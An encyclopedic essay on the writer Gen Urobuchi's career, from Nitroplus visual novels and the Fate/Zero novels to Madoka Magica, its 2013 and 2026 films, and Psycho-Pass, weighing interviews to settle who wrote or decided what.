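# Gen Urobuchi: from Nitroplus visual novels to anime screenwriting

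## The early games and the Fate/Zero novels, 2000 to 2010

Gen Urobuchi (born in Tokyo on 20 December 1972) is a Japanese writer of visual novels, prose fiction and screenplays. Outside Japan he is best known for three television anime of 2011 and 2012: *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*, for which he wrote every script; *Fate/Zero*, an adaptation of his novels; and *Psycho-Pass*. He also wrote most of the live-action superhero series *Kamen Rider Gaim* (2013 to 2014). Two films with screenplays by him came out in 2026, a sequel to *Madoka Magica* and a sequel to his 2014 film *Expelled from Paradise*. Since his debut he has worked at Nitroplus, a Tokyo company that became known for its adult visual novels, and he is now its vice-president. He spent most of his first decade there on games and novels, which take far fewer people to make than a television series.

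### Nitroplus and the visual novel

A visual novel is a computer game told mainly through text, still pictures and sound. The player mostly reads, and occasionally chooses from a short list of options. A choice can send the story down a different route with its own scenes and ending, so a single work may have half a dozen endings, some of which unlock only after the player has finished others. Around 2000, many Japanese visual novels were adult PC games with sex scenes, which publishers usually cut from the console versions.

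Urobuchi had wanted to write novels. At a convention in Germany, he told fans that Stephen King's short stories had given him the idea of becoming a writer. He tried writing some stories of his own, wasn't happy with them, and then applied to write for Nitroplus. This account comes from an attendee's notes on what an interpreter said, in Puella Magi Wiki's *Nitro+ Q&A Panels at Animagic 2013*, so the gist is more reliable than the wording. Elsewhere he has said that two 1996 games by the developer Leaf, *Shizuku* and *Kizuato*, convinced him that games had the range of expression he wanted. Both are text-heavy horror stories sold as adult games.

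Nitroplus writers had to work with the adult label for commercial reasons. In the interview *Gen Urobuchi* (2014), Heidi Kemps asked Urobuchi whether the common view that PC games needed sex scenes to sell had made him feel freed or pressured. He replied that his first aim was to make something interesting, and that sexual elements that helped with that were "not pointless". His colleague Vio Shimokura goes further and sees the company's start in adult games as the root of its identity, according to Automaton's *Nitroplus's identity is rooted in its origins as an adult game developer*.

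Nitroplus's first game, *Phantom of Inferno*, went on sale on 25 February 2000, but the company's founding is usually dated to June 2000. Urobuchi told Kemps that he was a founding member and that Nitroplus was a subdivision of a larger company, Digiturbo, set up to give its staff more freedom. Digiturbo also published the later DVD version of *Phantom*. A team inside Digiturbo probably released the game under the Nitroplus name, and the separate company followed a few months later. This is an inference from the dates, but it would explain the discrepancy. It would also allow for Urobuchi having both "applied" to Nitroplus and helped to found it.

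In June 2024 CyberAgent, a Japanese internet and games group, bought 72.5 percent of Nitroplus for 16.7 billion yen. According to CyberAgent, Nitroplus made the approach because it wanted a parent company to take over administration and distribution while its own staff of about 85 concentrated on making things.

### *Phantom of Inferno* and the games that followed

Urobuchi wrote and directed *Phantom*. A fifteen-year-old Japanese tourist in America witnesses a killing by Inferno, a federation of crime syndicates. Inferno catches him, and a scientist called Scythe Master wipes his memory with drugs and hypnosis. Forced to join or die, he becomes Zwei, German for "two". His trainer is Ein, "one", a girl whom Scythe Master remade in the same way and who now holds the title Phantom, given to Inferno's best assassin. Neither remembers their past, and both owe their skill at killing to the man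 who erased it. The story is about whether people made into tools can get a life back, and what harm comes to those around them.

The player faces that question in a rather cruel way in the routes. In the second chapter Zwei, who now knows that his real name is Reiji Azuma, shelters a girl named Cal. A bomb destroys their loft, and Reiji assumes she is dead. The player can have him hide or kill everyone in revenge. If he takes revenge, he kills more than twenty men at Inferno's headquarters and dies of his wounds. But Cal was out when the bomb went off. She waits for him, as he had told her to, and on the third morning calls him a liar. If he hides, in one version of that branch she comes home from shopping and the two of them run away together. The player knows only what Reiji knows, and so can't tell which choice is better.

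The other endings vary widely. In one, Reiji gets home to Japan early, glimpses Ein in a crowd, and from then on fears that his ordinary life is a dream from which he will wake as a killer. In another, he shoots Claudia, the executive who had been using him, and five years later takes over Inferno. In "Southbound", he waits in a desert warehouse for Ein to come and kill him. She asks him to kill her instead, but neither can do it, and they drive south. So Urobuchi's first published work already contains endings in which damaged people carry on, alongside some very bleak ones.

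*Phantom* was adapted as a three-part video anime in 2004 and as a 26-episode television series in 2009, made by the studio Bee Train with Yōsuke Kuroda as head writer. The series ends differently from the corresponding ending in the game. When asked about this in Germany, Urobuchi said the makers had done a good job. Nitroplus remade the game for the Xbox 360 in 2012, using the anime's character designs and cast, and released the remake on Steam with English and Chinese text in September 2026.

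Urobuchi's *Vampirdzhija Vjedogonia* (2001) is an action story about a student who must hunt down the vampire that bit him before he turns into one. In *Kikokugai: The Cyber Slayer* (2002), a swordsman hunts five enemies in a future Shanghai of gangs and cyborg assassins. The game borrows from *wuxia*, the Chinese martial-arts fiction of Jin Yong and Gu Long, and Urobuchi later turned it into a two-volume novel. *Zoku Satsuriku no Django* (2007) is his homage to the Italian western, with three women outlaws in the leads. He also directed or supervised several Nitroplus games that other people wrote, including *Demonbane* (2003).

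### *Saya no Uta*

*Saya no Uta* ("The Song of Saya"), released in December 2003, is much shorter than *Phantom*, and its plot develops from one idea. Fuminori Sakisaka, a medical student, survives a car crash that kills his parents. Surgeons save him, but the injury severely distorts his perception. To him, rooms look plastered with flesh and organs, people look like shapeless monsters and speak in grunts he can barely follow, and ordinary food tastes foul. He is close to suicide when he meets Saya, the only being who looks human to him. She comes from another world, and the sight of her drives other people mad. They move in together and come to live only for each other. *Saya no Uta* is an adult game, and its sexual content involving a childlike character has drawn criticism.

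Urobuchi has the reader share Fuminori's damaged perception before showing what is really there. The pictures first show what Fuminori sees, so his worried friends appear as lumps of meat and his irritation with them seems almost reasonable. When he finds Saya eating something that looks like fruit and tries a piece, it tastes sweet, and it is his first pleasant meal in a long while. The story then moves to his friend Koji, who sees normally and has begun to investigate. Koji opens Fuminori's refrigerator and finds human remains, including those of his own girlfriend. The reader has already watched Fuminori enjoy such a meal and found it touching. Each scene accurately shows what its character perceives, and the horror comes from having agreed with Fuminori.

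The reader makes only two choices, one as Fuminori and one as Koji. The first comes when Saya offers to restore Fuminori's perception. If he accepts, he sees the world properly again and goes to a mental hospital for the killings. He talks to Saya once more, but through a closed door, because she will not let him see what she is. If he refuses, the story continues until Koji must choose whether to telephone Fuminori or the doctor, Ryoko. If he calls Fuminori, Koji dies, and Saya then releases spores that turn all life on earth into her own kind while Fuminori watches with joy. If he calls Ryoko, then Saya, Fuminori and Ryoko all die. Koji survives with hallucinations and keeps a revolver with a single bullet to kill himself when he can bear no more.

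Automaton's *Saya no Uta author Gen Urobuchi thinks audiences no longer crave "poison"* quotes Urobuchi as saying that "every ending can be seen as a bad ending". Whether an ending of *Saya no Uta* seems bad depends on the point of view. The end of the world is a triumph for the two lovers, while the hospital ending, the gentlest of the three, separates them.

Urobuchi took the mood and the monster of *Saya no Uta* from H. P. Lovecraft, the American writer of cosmic horror, partly by way of *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop role-playing game based on Lovecraft's stories. In an interview with Mendez and Uehira (2011), *Fate/Zero Screenwriter Gen Urobuchi*, he called it the most memorable such game he had played and a particular influence on *Saya no Uta*. He told the German audience that the first *Silent Hill*, a horror video game, had made him want a hero with distorted senses. Readers often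 add a third source, the "Resurrection" part of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Phoenix*, in which a young man survives a fatal accident with an artificial brain, sees living people as crude lumps, and falls in love with a robot who looks to him like a beautiful woman. The plots are so similar that a debt seems very probable, but he did not mention Tezuka on either occasion.

An American publisher issued a three-part comic adaptation in 2010, which critics panned for softening the story. Urobuchi said in 2013 that Nitroplus had considered a live-action version if the comic did well, and that no producer would risk money on an anime. Sales of the game revived after *Madoka Magica*, and he has said it then earned at least as much as a new release would have. Around the same time, he described Nitroplus as a company for people who prefer excitement to reassurance, and compared its work to spicy and sour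 food, flavours that can signal poison. His view had shifted by the more recent interview that Automaton reported, in which he said that audiences now probably want an "antidote" to a cruel world and that younger writers should supply it.

### A prequel with its ending already written

In January 2004 the developer Type-Moon released *Fate/stay night*, a visual novel written by Kinoko Nasu with art by Takashi Takeuchi. Seven mages in a Japanese city each summon a hero from history or legend, called a Servant, and the pairs fight until one is left to claim a wish from the Holy Grail. The game covers the fifth such war and often refers to the fourth, which ended ten years earlier in a fire that destroyed part of the city. Nasu and Takeuchi approached Urobuchi in 2004 about writing the story of the fourth war. Type-Moon published it as *Fate/Zero*, in four illustrated volumes, between December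 2006 and December 2007.

Fate/Zero was more collaborative than the name on its cover suggests. Urobuchi told Mendez and Uehira that he drafted the plot and the new characters and submitted them to Nasu. He said Nasu accepted about nine-tenths of the proposals because they were "already Nasu-san's ideas", and Nasu named every new character but one. In an interview in Germany, Urobuchi gave himself somewhat more credit, saying that he had discussed all the Servants' backgrounds with Nasu but had researched and invented a good deal himself. The difference may reflect modesty in the first interview and memory in the second. Either way, the two worked closely together, and Nasu had the final say over his fictional world.

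*Fate/stay night* also set strict limits on *Fate/Zero*. In it Saber, a female King Arthur, recalls that her previous master, Kiritsugu Emiya, spoke to her only three times in the whole war. Because the two leads could hardly talk to each other, Urobuchi had them both talk to Kiritsugu's wife, Irisviel, so that readers could follow their quarrel. He also had to limit the quarrel. If Saber came to distrust Kiritsugu too deeply, she could not plausibly open up ten years later to Shiro, his adopted son and the hero of *Fate/stay night*.

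In return, he did not have to invent an outcome. Readers of the game knew that the war would end in fire and that the priest Kirei Kotomine would come out of it a villain. They did not know why, so the story focused more on what the characters believed.

Kiritsugu, the clearest case, is a contract killer whose rule is to kill the smaller group when two groups cannot both live. He learned it as a boy, when he could not bring himself to kill a friend who was turning into a blood-drinking monster and begged to die. The infection spread and wiped out their island village. He then shot his own father, whose research had caused the infection and who meant to continue. Years later, the woman who had trained him was alone in the cockpit of an airliner full of the same creatures, trying to land, and he shot the plane down over the sea. He hates the rule and wants the Grail so that he can wish for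 an end to all conflict, which might make the rule unnecessary.

When Kiritsugu reaches the Grail, it answers him in a vision, speaking in Irisviel's form. It describes the last five hundred people alive, three hundred on one ship and two hundred on another. Both hulls are leaking, only Kiritsugu can mend them, and he has time for one. He chooses the three hundred. The two hundred seize him and demand that he save their ship first, so he kills them. The survivors then divide between two new ships, two hundred on one and one hundred on the other, and both spring a leak. He kills the hundred. By favouring the majority each time, he has killed three hundred people to save two hundred.

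Saving most of the people in each round can still leave almost nobody alive if there are enough rounds. If he saves a share *p* of them each time, *N* × *p*ⁿ of the original *N* people are left after *n* rounds. When *p* is 60 percent, fewer than 8 percent are left after five rounds.

This argument works against Kiritsugu, though it is weak as a general argument against weighing lives because it assumes that the leaks never stop and that nobody learns to build a better ship. The Grail can grant a wish only by means that the wisher can imagine, and Kiritsugu has never imagined any means except killing some people to save others. It would therefore bring about his world peace by killing everyone except the handful of people he loves. When he sees this, he applies his rule one last time. He kills his wife and daughter in the vision for the sake of everyone else, then orders Saber to destroy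 the Grail. Its contents spill out and start the fire that readers had been expecting since 2004. He digs through the ruins and finds one living child, Shiro.

Some critics thought the fixed ending limited the story too much. The blog Lost in Anime wrote in its review of the screen version that *Fate/Zero* could not escape "the prison of Fate/Stay Night", and it doubted that the experience had any lasting meaning. According to Siliconera, Nasu told the staff of a later *Fate/stay night* anime that the two stories had different authors and goals, and that forcing them together would ruin the mood.

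### The afterword to volume 1

The passage people quote most often about Urobuchi comes from his afterword to the first volume of *Fate/Zero*, which English readers know through fan translations. In it he says he wants to write stories that warm people's hearts, and admits that anyone who knows his work will take this for a joke. He explains that he used to be able to leave a hero battered but still determined, and that at some point he lost the ability. He argues, partly from physics, that things left to themselves get worse, so a happy ending has to go against the way the universe works.

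Translations of the harshest line differ. In *Butchering Fate*, a student magazine article by Nelson (2020), Urobuchi feels contempt for "the thing men call happiness", while another circulating version says hatred. Both words are English guesses at one Japanese phrase in a playful, self-mocking text, so neither is a sound basis for a theory of his outlook. His claim about his work is easier to check, and *Phantom* supports it, since "Southbound" is the kind of ending he says he could once write.

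In a less quoted part of the afterword, summarized in Puella Magi Wiki's *Gen Urobuchi*, Urobuchi says that he felt unable to write a perfect ending, that Type-Moon offered him a story that didn't require one, and that the offer had probably saved his career. Five years later he gave Mendez and Uehira a rather different explanation. He told them he had believed that only work expressing his own thoughts was sincere, and that adapting someone else's story was not. Writing *Fate/Zero* restored his pleasure in writing, and he had since been able to write for entertainment with less pressure. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since borrowing Nasu's world relieved him of worries about both endings and originality.

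### Blassreiter and the meaning of a credit

The *Fate/Zero* anime, directed by Ei Aoki at the studio ufotable, reached television in October 2011. Loo (2010), in *Fate/Zero Novel Gets Ufotable Anime Along With Manga*, had reported the project in December 2010. Urobuchi's role in the anime is easy to mistake. Days before the premiere, he wrote on Twitter that he was not scripting it. Sherman (2011), in *Gen Urobuchi Clarifies Writing Role on Fate/Zero Anime*, reported that he approved the final script of each episode and gave advice at recording sessions. Less than a month later, the same news site ran the Mendez and Uehira interview, which calls him the screenwriter in its headline.

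Japanese credits separate these jobs. *Original creator* goes to the person whose story or concept lies underneath, who may not have written a line of the script. *Series composition* is the head writer's credit, for planning the whole story and overseeing the episode scripts. A *script* credit belongs to whoever wrote a particular episode. His anime credits for the games and novels of this period, together with his first original series, look like this:

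| Anime | Episodes | His credit | Scripts by him |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phantom: The Animation* (2004) | 3 | Original creator | 0 |
| *Blassreiter* (2008) | 24 | Series composition, script | 8 |
| *Phantom: Requiem for the Phantom* (2009) | 26 | Original scenario, script | 3 |
| *Fate/Zero*, first season (2011) | 13 | Original creator, script supervision | 0 |
| *Fate/Zero*, second season (2012) | 12 | Original creator | 0 |

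Gonzo's *Blassreiter* was the first anime Urobuchi wrote for. In a near-future Germany, the dead come back as creatures that can fuse with machines, and an armed police unit on motorcycles hunts them. The setting was the idea of the director, Ichirō Itano, who had visited the same German convention and wanted to use what he had seen there. Urobuchi planned the story as head writer and, according to Anime News Network's *Gen Urobuchi*, scripted episodes 10 to 12, 15 to 17, 22 and 23. Other people wrote the remaining two-thirds. He has described his move from games to anime as more or less unplanned. In Loveridge's *Sakura-Con 2012*, he says that his editor, Katsushi Ota, told him to write other things, the producer Atsuhiro Iwakami saw his work, and before he knew it he was writing screenplays.

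The games are better evidence of his own habits than a series like that can be, because he planned, wrote and directed them himself, including the scenes where Fuminori eats the fruit and Cal waits three mornings for a dead man. The early stories also share a pattern that is unlikely to have come from a colleague each time. Someone cut off from ordinary life by injury or training stays loyal to one person or principle, and the plot follows that loyalty to its end, even when the result is mass murder. He still had help. Chūō Higashiguchi, who drew Saya, worked out her look while reading the script as it arrived almost day by day, and Nasu vetted every Servant in *Fate/Zero*.

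Inferring Urobuchi's own beliefs from the pattern is riskier. He told Kemps that he finds characters with opposed ideologies easier to write, because he treats each one as an individual, and that good and evil need to be evenly matched so that either might win. A writer who works this way will make both Kiritsugu and the case against him persuasive, whatever he believes himself. A game script also can't show how he behaves when a director wants a different ending or an artist's design changes what a scene means. That evidence has to come from the people who worked with him.

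## Madoka Magica and its films: who decided what

*Puella Magi Madoka Magica* is a twelve-episode television anime by the studio Shaft that first aired in Japan between January and April 2011. It belongs to the magical-girl genre, in which schoolgirls transform into costumed heroines, usually guided by a small talking animal. The series credits its original creator as "Magica Quartet", a joint name for the director Akiyuki Shinbo, the manga artist Ume Aoki, Urobuchi, and the producer Atsuhiro Iwakami of Aniplex. The name doesn't show who contributed what, but the four have often discussed this in interviews, many of which fans have translated.

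### A meeting in October 2008

The fullest account is a round-table talk in the official guidebook of August 2011, available in English as Puella Magi Wiki's *Puella Magi Madoka Magica Official Guidebook "You Are Not Alone"*. Iwakami remembered Shinbo saying that the magical-girl format still had possibilities. Shinbo did not remember this and had thought the idea was Iwakami's. Iwakami brought in Urobuchi and Aoki, and he used his old emails to date the first meeting to October 2008.

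Urobuchi came without prepared ideas and said whatever occurred to him. The others accepted nearly all of it, and he began to worry that he would have to turn it into a plot. Iwakami then wrote up everyone's suggestions. The guidebook reproduces a planning memo, probably this write-up, which begins with the idea that a magical girl becomes a witch when her wish comes true. It also includes a friendship between an idealist and a realist, and a cute animal guide who is "so cruel because he knows everything". So the central idea of the series was on paper before there was any script. The memo doesn't record who thought of it, but it was most likely Urobuchi, because the others took up so many of his suggestions.

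Iwakami asked for magical girls of middle-school age who fight. Shinbo insisted on having "magical girl" in the title but otherwise gave few instructions, which unsettled Urobuchi. In a July 2011 interview, translated in Puella Magi Wiki's *NewType 2011-07*, Urobuchi said that on his two earlier series he had learned to find out what the director wanted and write that. He realised only later that Shinbo preferred to get as much as possible out of whatever the writer came up with.

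Urobuchi had two models. In a 2026 interview reported in Automaton West's *Gen Urobuchi says he wouldn't be able to write Madoka Magica today*, he recalled that the team had shown him *Magical Girl Lyrical Nanoha* and *Le Portrait de Petit Cossette*. Shinbo had directed both in 2004, the first a magical-girl series with a lot of combat and the second a gothic horror story. The minutes of a design meeting in May 2010 support Urobuchi's recollection. They mention the same two titles and record Shinbo asking for something completely unlike *Nanoha* that would follow on from *Cossette*. When his colleagues brought this up a year later, Shinbo couldn't remember saying it.

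Urobuchi wrote roughly one script a month from the end of 2008 to the end of 2009. He was used to about 30 percent of a script surviving, and was uneasy when the first drafts of *Madoka* went through almost unchanged. Iwakami did cut the planned thirteen episodes to twelve, so he could sell them on six discs of two episodes each.

### What a wish costs

The plot depends on a contract whose terms come out one at a time. Kyubey, a white, catlike creature, offers to grant a girl any one wish. In return, she must fight witches, monsters that hide from ordinary people and drive them to their deaths. Kyubey doesn't mention that it will move her soul from her body into a jewel, the Soul Gem. This makes her body easier to repair, but it dies if the gem is too far away.

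A magical girl's gem darkens when she uses magic and when she despairs. She can clean it only with a Grief Seed, which witches often leave behind when they die, so she has to keep hunting them. If the gem darkens completely, it becomes a Grief Seed and a new witch hatches from it, which means that magical girls have been killing their predecessors. The change from hope to despair releases a great deal of energy, which Kyubey's species collects to delay the end of the universe. Urobuchi had already drawn on the same physics in his *Fate/Zero* afterword.

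Sayaka Miki, the best friend of the heroine Madoka Kaname, goes through every stage of this. She loves Kyosuke, a violinist with a crippled hand, and her wish heals it. Then Madoka, trying to stop a fight, throws Sayaka's gem off a bridge, and Sayaka falls dead, reviving only when another girl returns the gem. Once she knows what she has become, she feels that she can't ask Kyosuke to love her. Her classmate Hitomi loves him too and gives Sayaka a day to speak first, but Sayaka says nothing. She fights recklessly and refuses to clean her gem, determined to show that she wants nothing for herself. On a train she hears two men boasting about how they exploit women, and wonders whether such people are worth protecting. Soon afterwards she becomes a witch. Kyoko, a former rival who has grown fond of her, dies destroying the witch.

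Sayaka's wish comes true exactly as she worded it, and Kyosuke plays again without knowing why. She is ruined because she also wanted him to love her, which she never asked for. Urobuchi decided that she would fall before he knew why. His original proposal has her despairing in episode 9, with the bracketed note "caused by Kamijou?" (Kyosuke's surname). At that stage Kyosuke was a boy with an incurable illness. Urobuchi added the rivalry with Hitomi when he wrote the scripts, and based the men on the train on a conversation he had overheard in a crowded carriage.

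Madoka goes almost the whole series without making a contract. Her classmate Homura Akemi has repeatedly relived the same month to keep her from dying or making one, and each attempt has increased the power Madoka would have as a magical girl. In the last episode, Madoka wishes to erase all witches, past and future, before they are born.

After Madoka's wish, girls still trade their souls for a wish, fight monsters and die young, and Kyubey still collects energy, though less efficiently. But when a girl's soul gem is about to turn her into a witch, Madoka appears and the girl vanishes in peace instead. Sayaka still heals Kyosuke and disappears, this time without regret. Kiritsugu in *Fate/Zero* wished for peace with no idea how to bring it about, whereas Madoka has seen how the system works and asks to remove one specific step. Her wish also covers the witch she would have become herself.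 It turns her from a person into a rule, which the other girls call the Law of Cycles, and only Homura remembers that she ever lived.

### From script to screen

The scripts changed little on paper, but a good deal on the way to the screen. Besides Aoki, the main contributor was Gekidan Inu Curry, an art team that works with collage and cut-out figures. Shinbo thought of asking them one evening, on the way from a script meeting to a bar. In a magazine interview summarized in Puella Magi Wiki's *Megami Magazine 2011-02*, the staff described the team's job as connecting Shinbo's style, Aoki's characters and Urobuchi's scripts. The guidebook talk gives these examples:

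| What Urobuchi wrote or proposed | What viewers saw | Whose change |
|---|---|---|
| Mami in red, Kyoko in yellow | Mami in yellow, Kyoko in red | Aoki |
| Witches without names or descriptions | Named witches, each with her own strange world | Gekidan Inu Curry |
| Mami firing guns like a machine | Mami drinking a cup of tea after the fight | Gekidan Inu Curry |
| A spear fight in an alley too narrow for a spear | A spear that comes apart into a jointed staff | Shinbo |
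| Homura still fighting, somewhere outside Japan | The same, with huge black wings | Gekidan Inu Curry |

Urobuchi wrote little more for the final transformation than that Madoka turns into a concept in a void. He credited Shaft with making this convincing.

Aoki also influenced the scripts before she had finished any designs. Shinbo and Shaft had already animated her manga *Hidamari Sketch*, a gentle comedy about art students. Urobuchi told *NewType* that he wrote Madoka as if she were Yuno, the manga's heroine, because he had no such character in himself. He then put Homura, his own type of character, opposite her.

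In 2014 Kemps asked Urobuchi whether he saw himself in pure-hearted characters like Madoka. He laughed and said he sometimes wants to destroy such people. Puella Magi Wiki's page on Urobuchi quotes this in a list of examples of his cruelty, but omits the laugh and his next remark, that his real aim is something compelling.

While the actors were recording, the director, Shinbo, came to feel so sorry for Sayaka that he and Iwakami asked Urobuchi whether she could come back to life in the last episode. Urobuchi refused, telling them it was too late.

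### Hiding the turn until episode 3

In the third episode, a witch bites off the head of Mami, the experienced older girl who has been teaching Madoka and Sayaka. The first proposal already included her death, and the team prepared for it by making the opening episodes look conventional. Mami shouts the name of her special attack, as magical girls usually do. Urobuchi said he named it only to mislead viewers, and no other girl needed a named attack after Mami died. Shinbo ordered an opening sequence with a standard transformation scene and held back the menacing closing song until episode 3. He also cut an image of Mami's and Kyoko's bodies lying beside Madoka, which Urobuchi had written into the first minutes of episode 1.

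Iwakami said in the guidebook that he had planned to announce Shinbo and Aoki first and Urobuchi about a month later, but the names leaked in 2010 and he released them all together. He denied the rumour that he had planned to hide Urobuchi's involvement until after the third episode. The wiki's page on Urobuchi, however, says the team at first meant to keep it secret. Shinbo said some viewers had expected trouble as soon as they saw who was writing, so the series can't have surprised everyone. Before the broadcast, fans were calling it *Chidamari Sketch*, a pun on Aoki's manga *Hidamari Sketch* and *chidamari*, the Japanese for a pool of blood.

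### Who proposed the ending of *Rebellion*

Urobuchi had not planned a sequel to *Madoka*. In Puella Magi Wiki's *Kirara Magica Interview Gen*, an English version of a Chinese translation, he says the staff had joked about a sequel until he suddenly had to write one. He also says *Madoka* was the first time he had so much creative freedom, because he had designed the concept and written the finished script himself. The interview must date from 2012, although the wiki's index lists it under August 2011, because he mentions a screening of episode 15 of *Fate/Zero*, from the 2012 season, and says the two *Madoka* compilation films are two months away.

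The new story reached cinemas in October 2013 as *Rebellion*. All five girls fight as a cheerful team in a city they can't leave. Homura discovers that the city exists inside her own Soul Gem. She is about to become a witch, and Kyubey has sealed off the gem to observe the Law of Cycles and learn to control it. Her friends break the seal, and Madoka comes to take Homura away. Homura grabs her and tears her human self out of the Law. Now calling herself a demon, Homura remakes the world so that Madoka can live an ordinary life without remembering any of this.

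Urobuchi's first outline, which Iwakami dates to mid-March 2011, ended sooner. In the film's 2014 guidebook, translated in Puella Magi Wiki's *Puella Magi Madoka Magica the Movie*, he said that the outline already centered on the false city, but that the city dissolved and Homura passed away peacefully. He wondered whether such a deceptive ending was acceptable. In the same talk, Shinbo argued that Madoka was wrong to let Homura alone remember her in the series, because this showed that Madoka was still attached to human life. Urobuchi replied that this point had really struck him when Shinbo first made it, and that it had led them to continue the story.

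Fan sites give more detail. The wiki's page on Urobuchi says that Shinbo suggested making Madoka and Homura enemies and that Urobuchi considered this a breakthrough, but it cites no interview. TV Tropes also credits Shinbo with the final twist, and says that he and Iwakami had asked for a more open ending. The source may be the brochure that cinemas sold in 2013, since Puella Magi Wiki's *Movie 3 Brochure* lists interviews with both Shinbo and Urobuchi. The guidebook supports the claims that an earlier ending was discarded and that Shinbo helped replace it, but not that he suggested making the two characters enemies. Urobuchi had also said in the 2012 interview, long before the release, that Shinbo supplied the guidelines everyone worked from. Most probably, then, Shinbo pushed for the story to continue past Homura's peaceful death and Urobuchi worked out how to do it.

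Others then changed the ending's tone. Aoki asked Urobuchi to soften Madoka's protest when Homura grabs her. In the script Homura had almost given up her humanity, and Chiwa Saito, who voices her, played the scene so fiercely that Shinbo slept badly after the recording. A few days later he and the producers decided to record it again, more gently. Urobuchi, who had not been at the session, thought the first take was perfect and admitted he might have insisted on it. The Avocado's *The Madoka Project* (2022), a fan essay, says Saito objected to the original ending and demanded the new recording herself. Shinbo's account contradicts this, as does sound director Yota Tsuruoka's in Puella Magi Wiki's *Rebellion Material Book*, a translation of the Blu-ray booklet.

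The film also grew after the first draft. Mitsutoshi Kubota, the head of Shaft, thought that draft would run about 70 minutes, but the finished film lasts nearly two hours. Urobuchi lengthened the happy opening because Shinbo wanted to see the characters in action together again. The storyboard artist, Shinsaku Sasaki, greatly expanded a gunfight between Homura and Mami, and Gekidan Inu Curry invented the tea party where the girls pacify a monster by feeding it.

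These recollections are least reliable about dates. In the 2014 talk, six months after the release of *Rebellion*, Urobuchi put its final draft at around summer 2013. But he had already talked about finishing it in the 2012 interview, and the wiki's index lists a November 2011 magazine comment on its completion. Either he or the translator was wrong by about two years. Memories of who spoke first are not much more reliable, as Shinbo's own lapses show. Nearly all the interviews also come from guidebooks, brochures and disc booklets, which would be unlikely to include a serious quarrel. The recollections are more convincing when the speaker credits someone else, as Urobuchi does with the ending, or when a dated document supports them.

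### Twelve years to *Walpurgisnacht: Rising*

The next film, *Walpurgisnacht: Rising*, opened in Japan on 28 August 2026. In it, Homura rules the world she has remade until girls whom the Law of Cycles once took away come back to restore it. Puella Magi Wiki's *Puella Magi Madoka Magica the Movie -Walpurgisnacht* gives a history of the script, citing the cinema pamphlet, magazine interviews and a tweet by Urobuchi.

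Discussions about a sequel began right after *Rebellion*, and Urobuchi finished a short outline in 2014. He had run out of ideas and meant to hand the series over to other writers. Iwakami then showed him a stack of notes by Doroinu of Gekidan Inu Curry about the state of Homura's new world and the origin of Walpurgisnacht, the giant witch of the television series. Urobuchi compared the job to cooking with ingredients someone else had prepared. He wrote the script between 2014 and 2015, after the superhero series *Kamen Rider Gaim*.

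Shinbo found Madoka's presence too weak. He had already asked for more of her in the first draft of *Rebellion*, and in 2015 he asked Urobuchi to rewrite the new script from her point of view. Urobuchi had no time, so he let the team revise it without him. Over the next few years, the team had another writer rework the same idea, tried a completely new script, and considered a television series. But Shinbo felt that dialogue by anyone other than Urobuchi didn't sound like *Madoka Magica*. Shortly before announcing the film in April 2021, the team went back to Urobuchi's script, which surprised Urobuchi. They left the first half mostly alone but substantially revised the second, adding more of Madoka and changing the ending.

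*Gen Urobuchi's original ending for Madoka Magica Walpurgisnacht Rising was adjusted* (Đorđe P, 2026), published on 1 October, reports on an interview Urobuchi gave to the news agency Kyodo. He said that 90 percent of the material was in place before he started, and that his task was to find an ending. The events of his ending are largely the same in the film, but he had the impression that the team had adjusted it to offer "a sense of salvation". He said that he usually removes characters by killing them, and that leaving out the shocks was a good decision that made the film much lighter to watch. According to the wiki, his version killed one of the new girls, Ding Xiang, as soon as her part in the plot was over, and he now thinks it would have been a terrible story to release unchanged.

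The two accounts differ slightly. In the Kyodo interview, Gekidan Inu Curry rather than Iwakami brought Urobuchi the notes, and Shinbo objected to the ending rather than to Madoka. Shinbo may have made both complaints, since the revision dealt with both. Neither account names who rewrote the ending. The film credits Urobuchi with the script, but he talks about its last part rather as a viewer might, giving his impression of what other people did. The ending is therefore poor evidence that he has mellowed, though his approval of it may be better evidence.

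### Looking back in 2026

In the *Automaton West* report, from around the time of the release, Urobuchi says he couldn't write *Madoka Magica* now. When he wrote it, he sympathised with the girls' troubles and could imagine what young people feared and wanted. He says he no longer understands what makes people who grew up with smartphones and social media happy or unhappy. In his tweet about the new film, he said its script, finished about a decade earlier, was the last for which he could write lines for cute girls unaided.

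This memory is warmer than his answer in 2011, when he told the guidebook's interviewer that he had no particularly strong feelings for any of the characters and picked Madoka's mother only when pressed. He may have been joking in 2011 or sentimental in 2026, but the earlier answer at least dates from the year of the broadcast.

The same report calls *Madoka* his first original anime, but a reader pointed out underneath that this is wrong. *Blassreiter*, on which he had been head writer, was also an original series. The statement is in the reporter's own words and isn't a quotation from Urobuchi, who had told *NewType* in 2011 that *Madoka* was his third anime. In an interview from that time, summarized in Puella Magi Wiki's *Animage 2011-02*, he made a narrower claim, which fits his credits, that *Madoka* was the first series for which anyone had trusted him with every script.

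## Psycho-Pass and later work: how much he wrote

Since *Madoka Magica*, Urobuchi's share of the scripts on a series has ranged from every episode to none at all. The credits of six series give these totals:

| Series | His scripts | Which episodes |
|---|---|---|
| *Puella Magi Madoka Magica* (2011) | 12 of 12 | All |
| *Psycho-Pass* (2012 to 2013) | 21 of 22 | All except 12 |
| *Gargantia on the Verdurous Planet* (2013) | 2 of 13 | 1 and 13 |
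| *Kamen Rider Gaim* (2013 to 2014) | 44 of 47 | All except 30, 37 and 47 |
| *Aldnoah.Zero*, first season (2014) | 3 of 12 | 1 to 3 |
| *Thunderbolt Fantasy* (2016 to 2024) | 51 of 51 | All |

A high count is good evidence that he worked out most of the scenes and dialogue, but a low count is harder to interpret. As head writer of *Gargantia*, he planned the whole story, although other people scripted eleven of its thirteen episodes. Scripts he shared also count the same as scripts he wrote alone, which matters for *Psycho-Pass*, where he had a co-writer. Finally, the totals don't account for later rewriting. Urobuchi has the script credit for *Walpurgisnacht: Rising*, even though his colleagues changed much of its second half.

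### *Psycho-Pass* and the Sibyl System

*Psycho-Pass* is a science-fiction police series for television from the studio Production I.G. Urobuchi supplied the story concept, served as head writer and worked on the scripts with the novelist Makoto Fukami. Naoyoshi Shiotani directed it, supervised by Katsuyuki Motohiro, a live-action director who had made the hit police drama *Bayside Shakedown*. Jonathan Clements, a historian of anime, suspects that Motohiro was behind the "anti-moe" policy, a refusal to include cute girls to appeal to male fans. He also guesses that the studio wanted a science-fiction world of its own after years of reviving *Ghost in the Shell*, which began as a 1980s manga. If he is right, other people had decided some of what the show would be before Urobuchi wrote anything.

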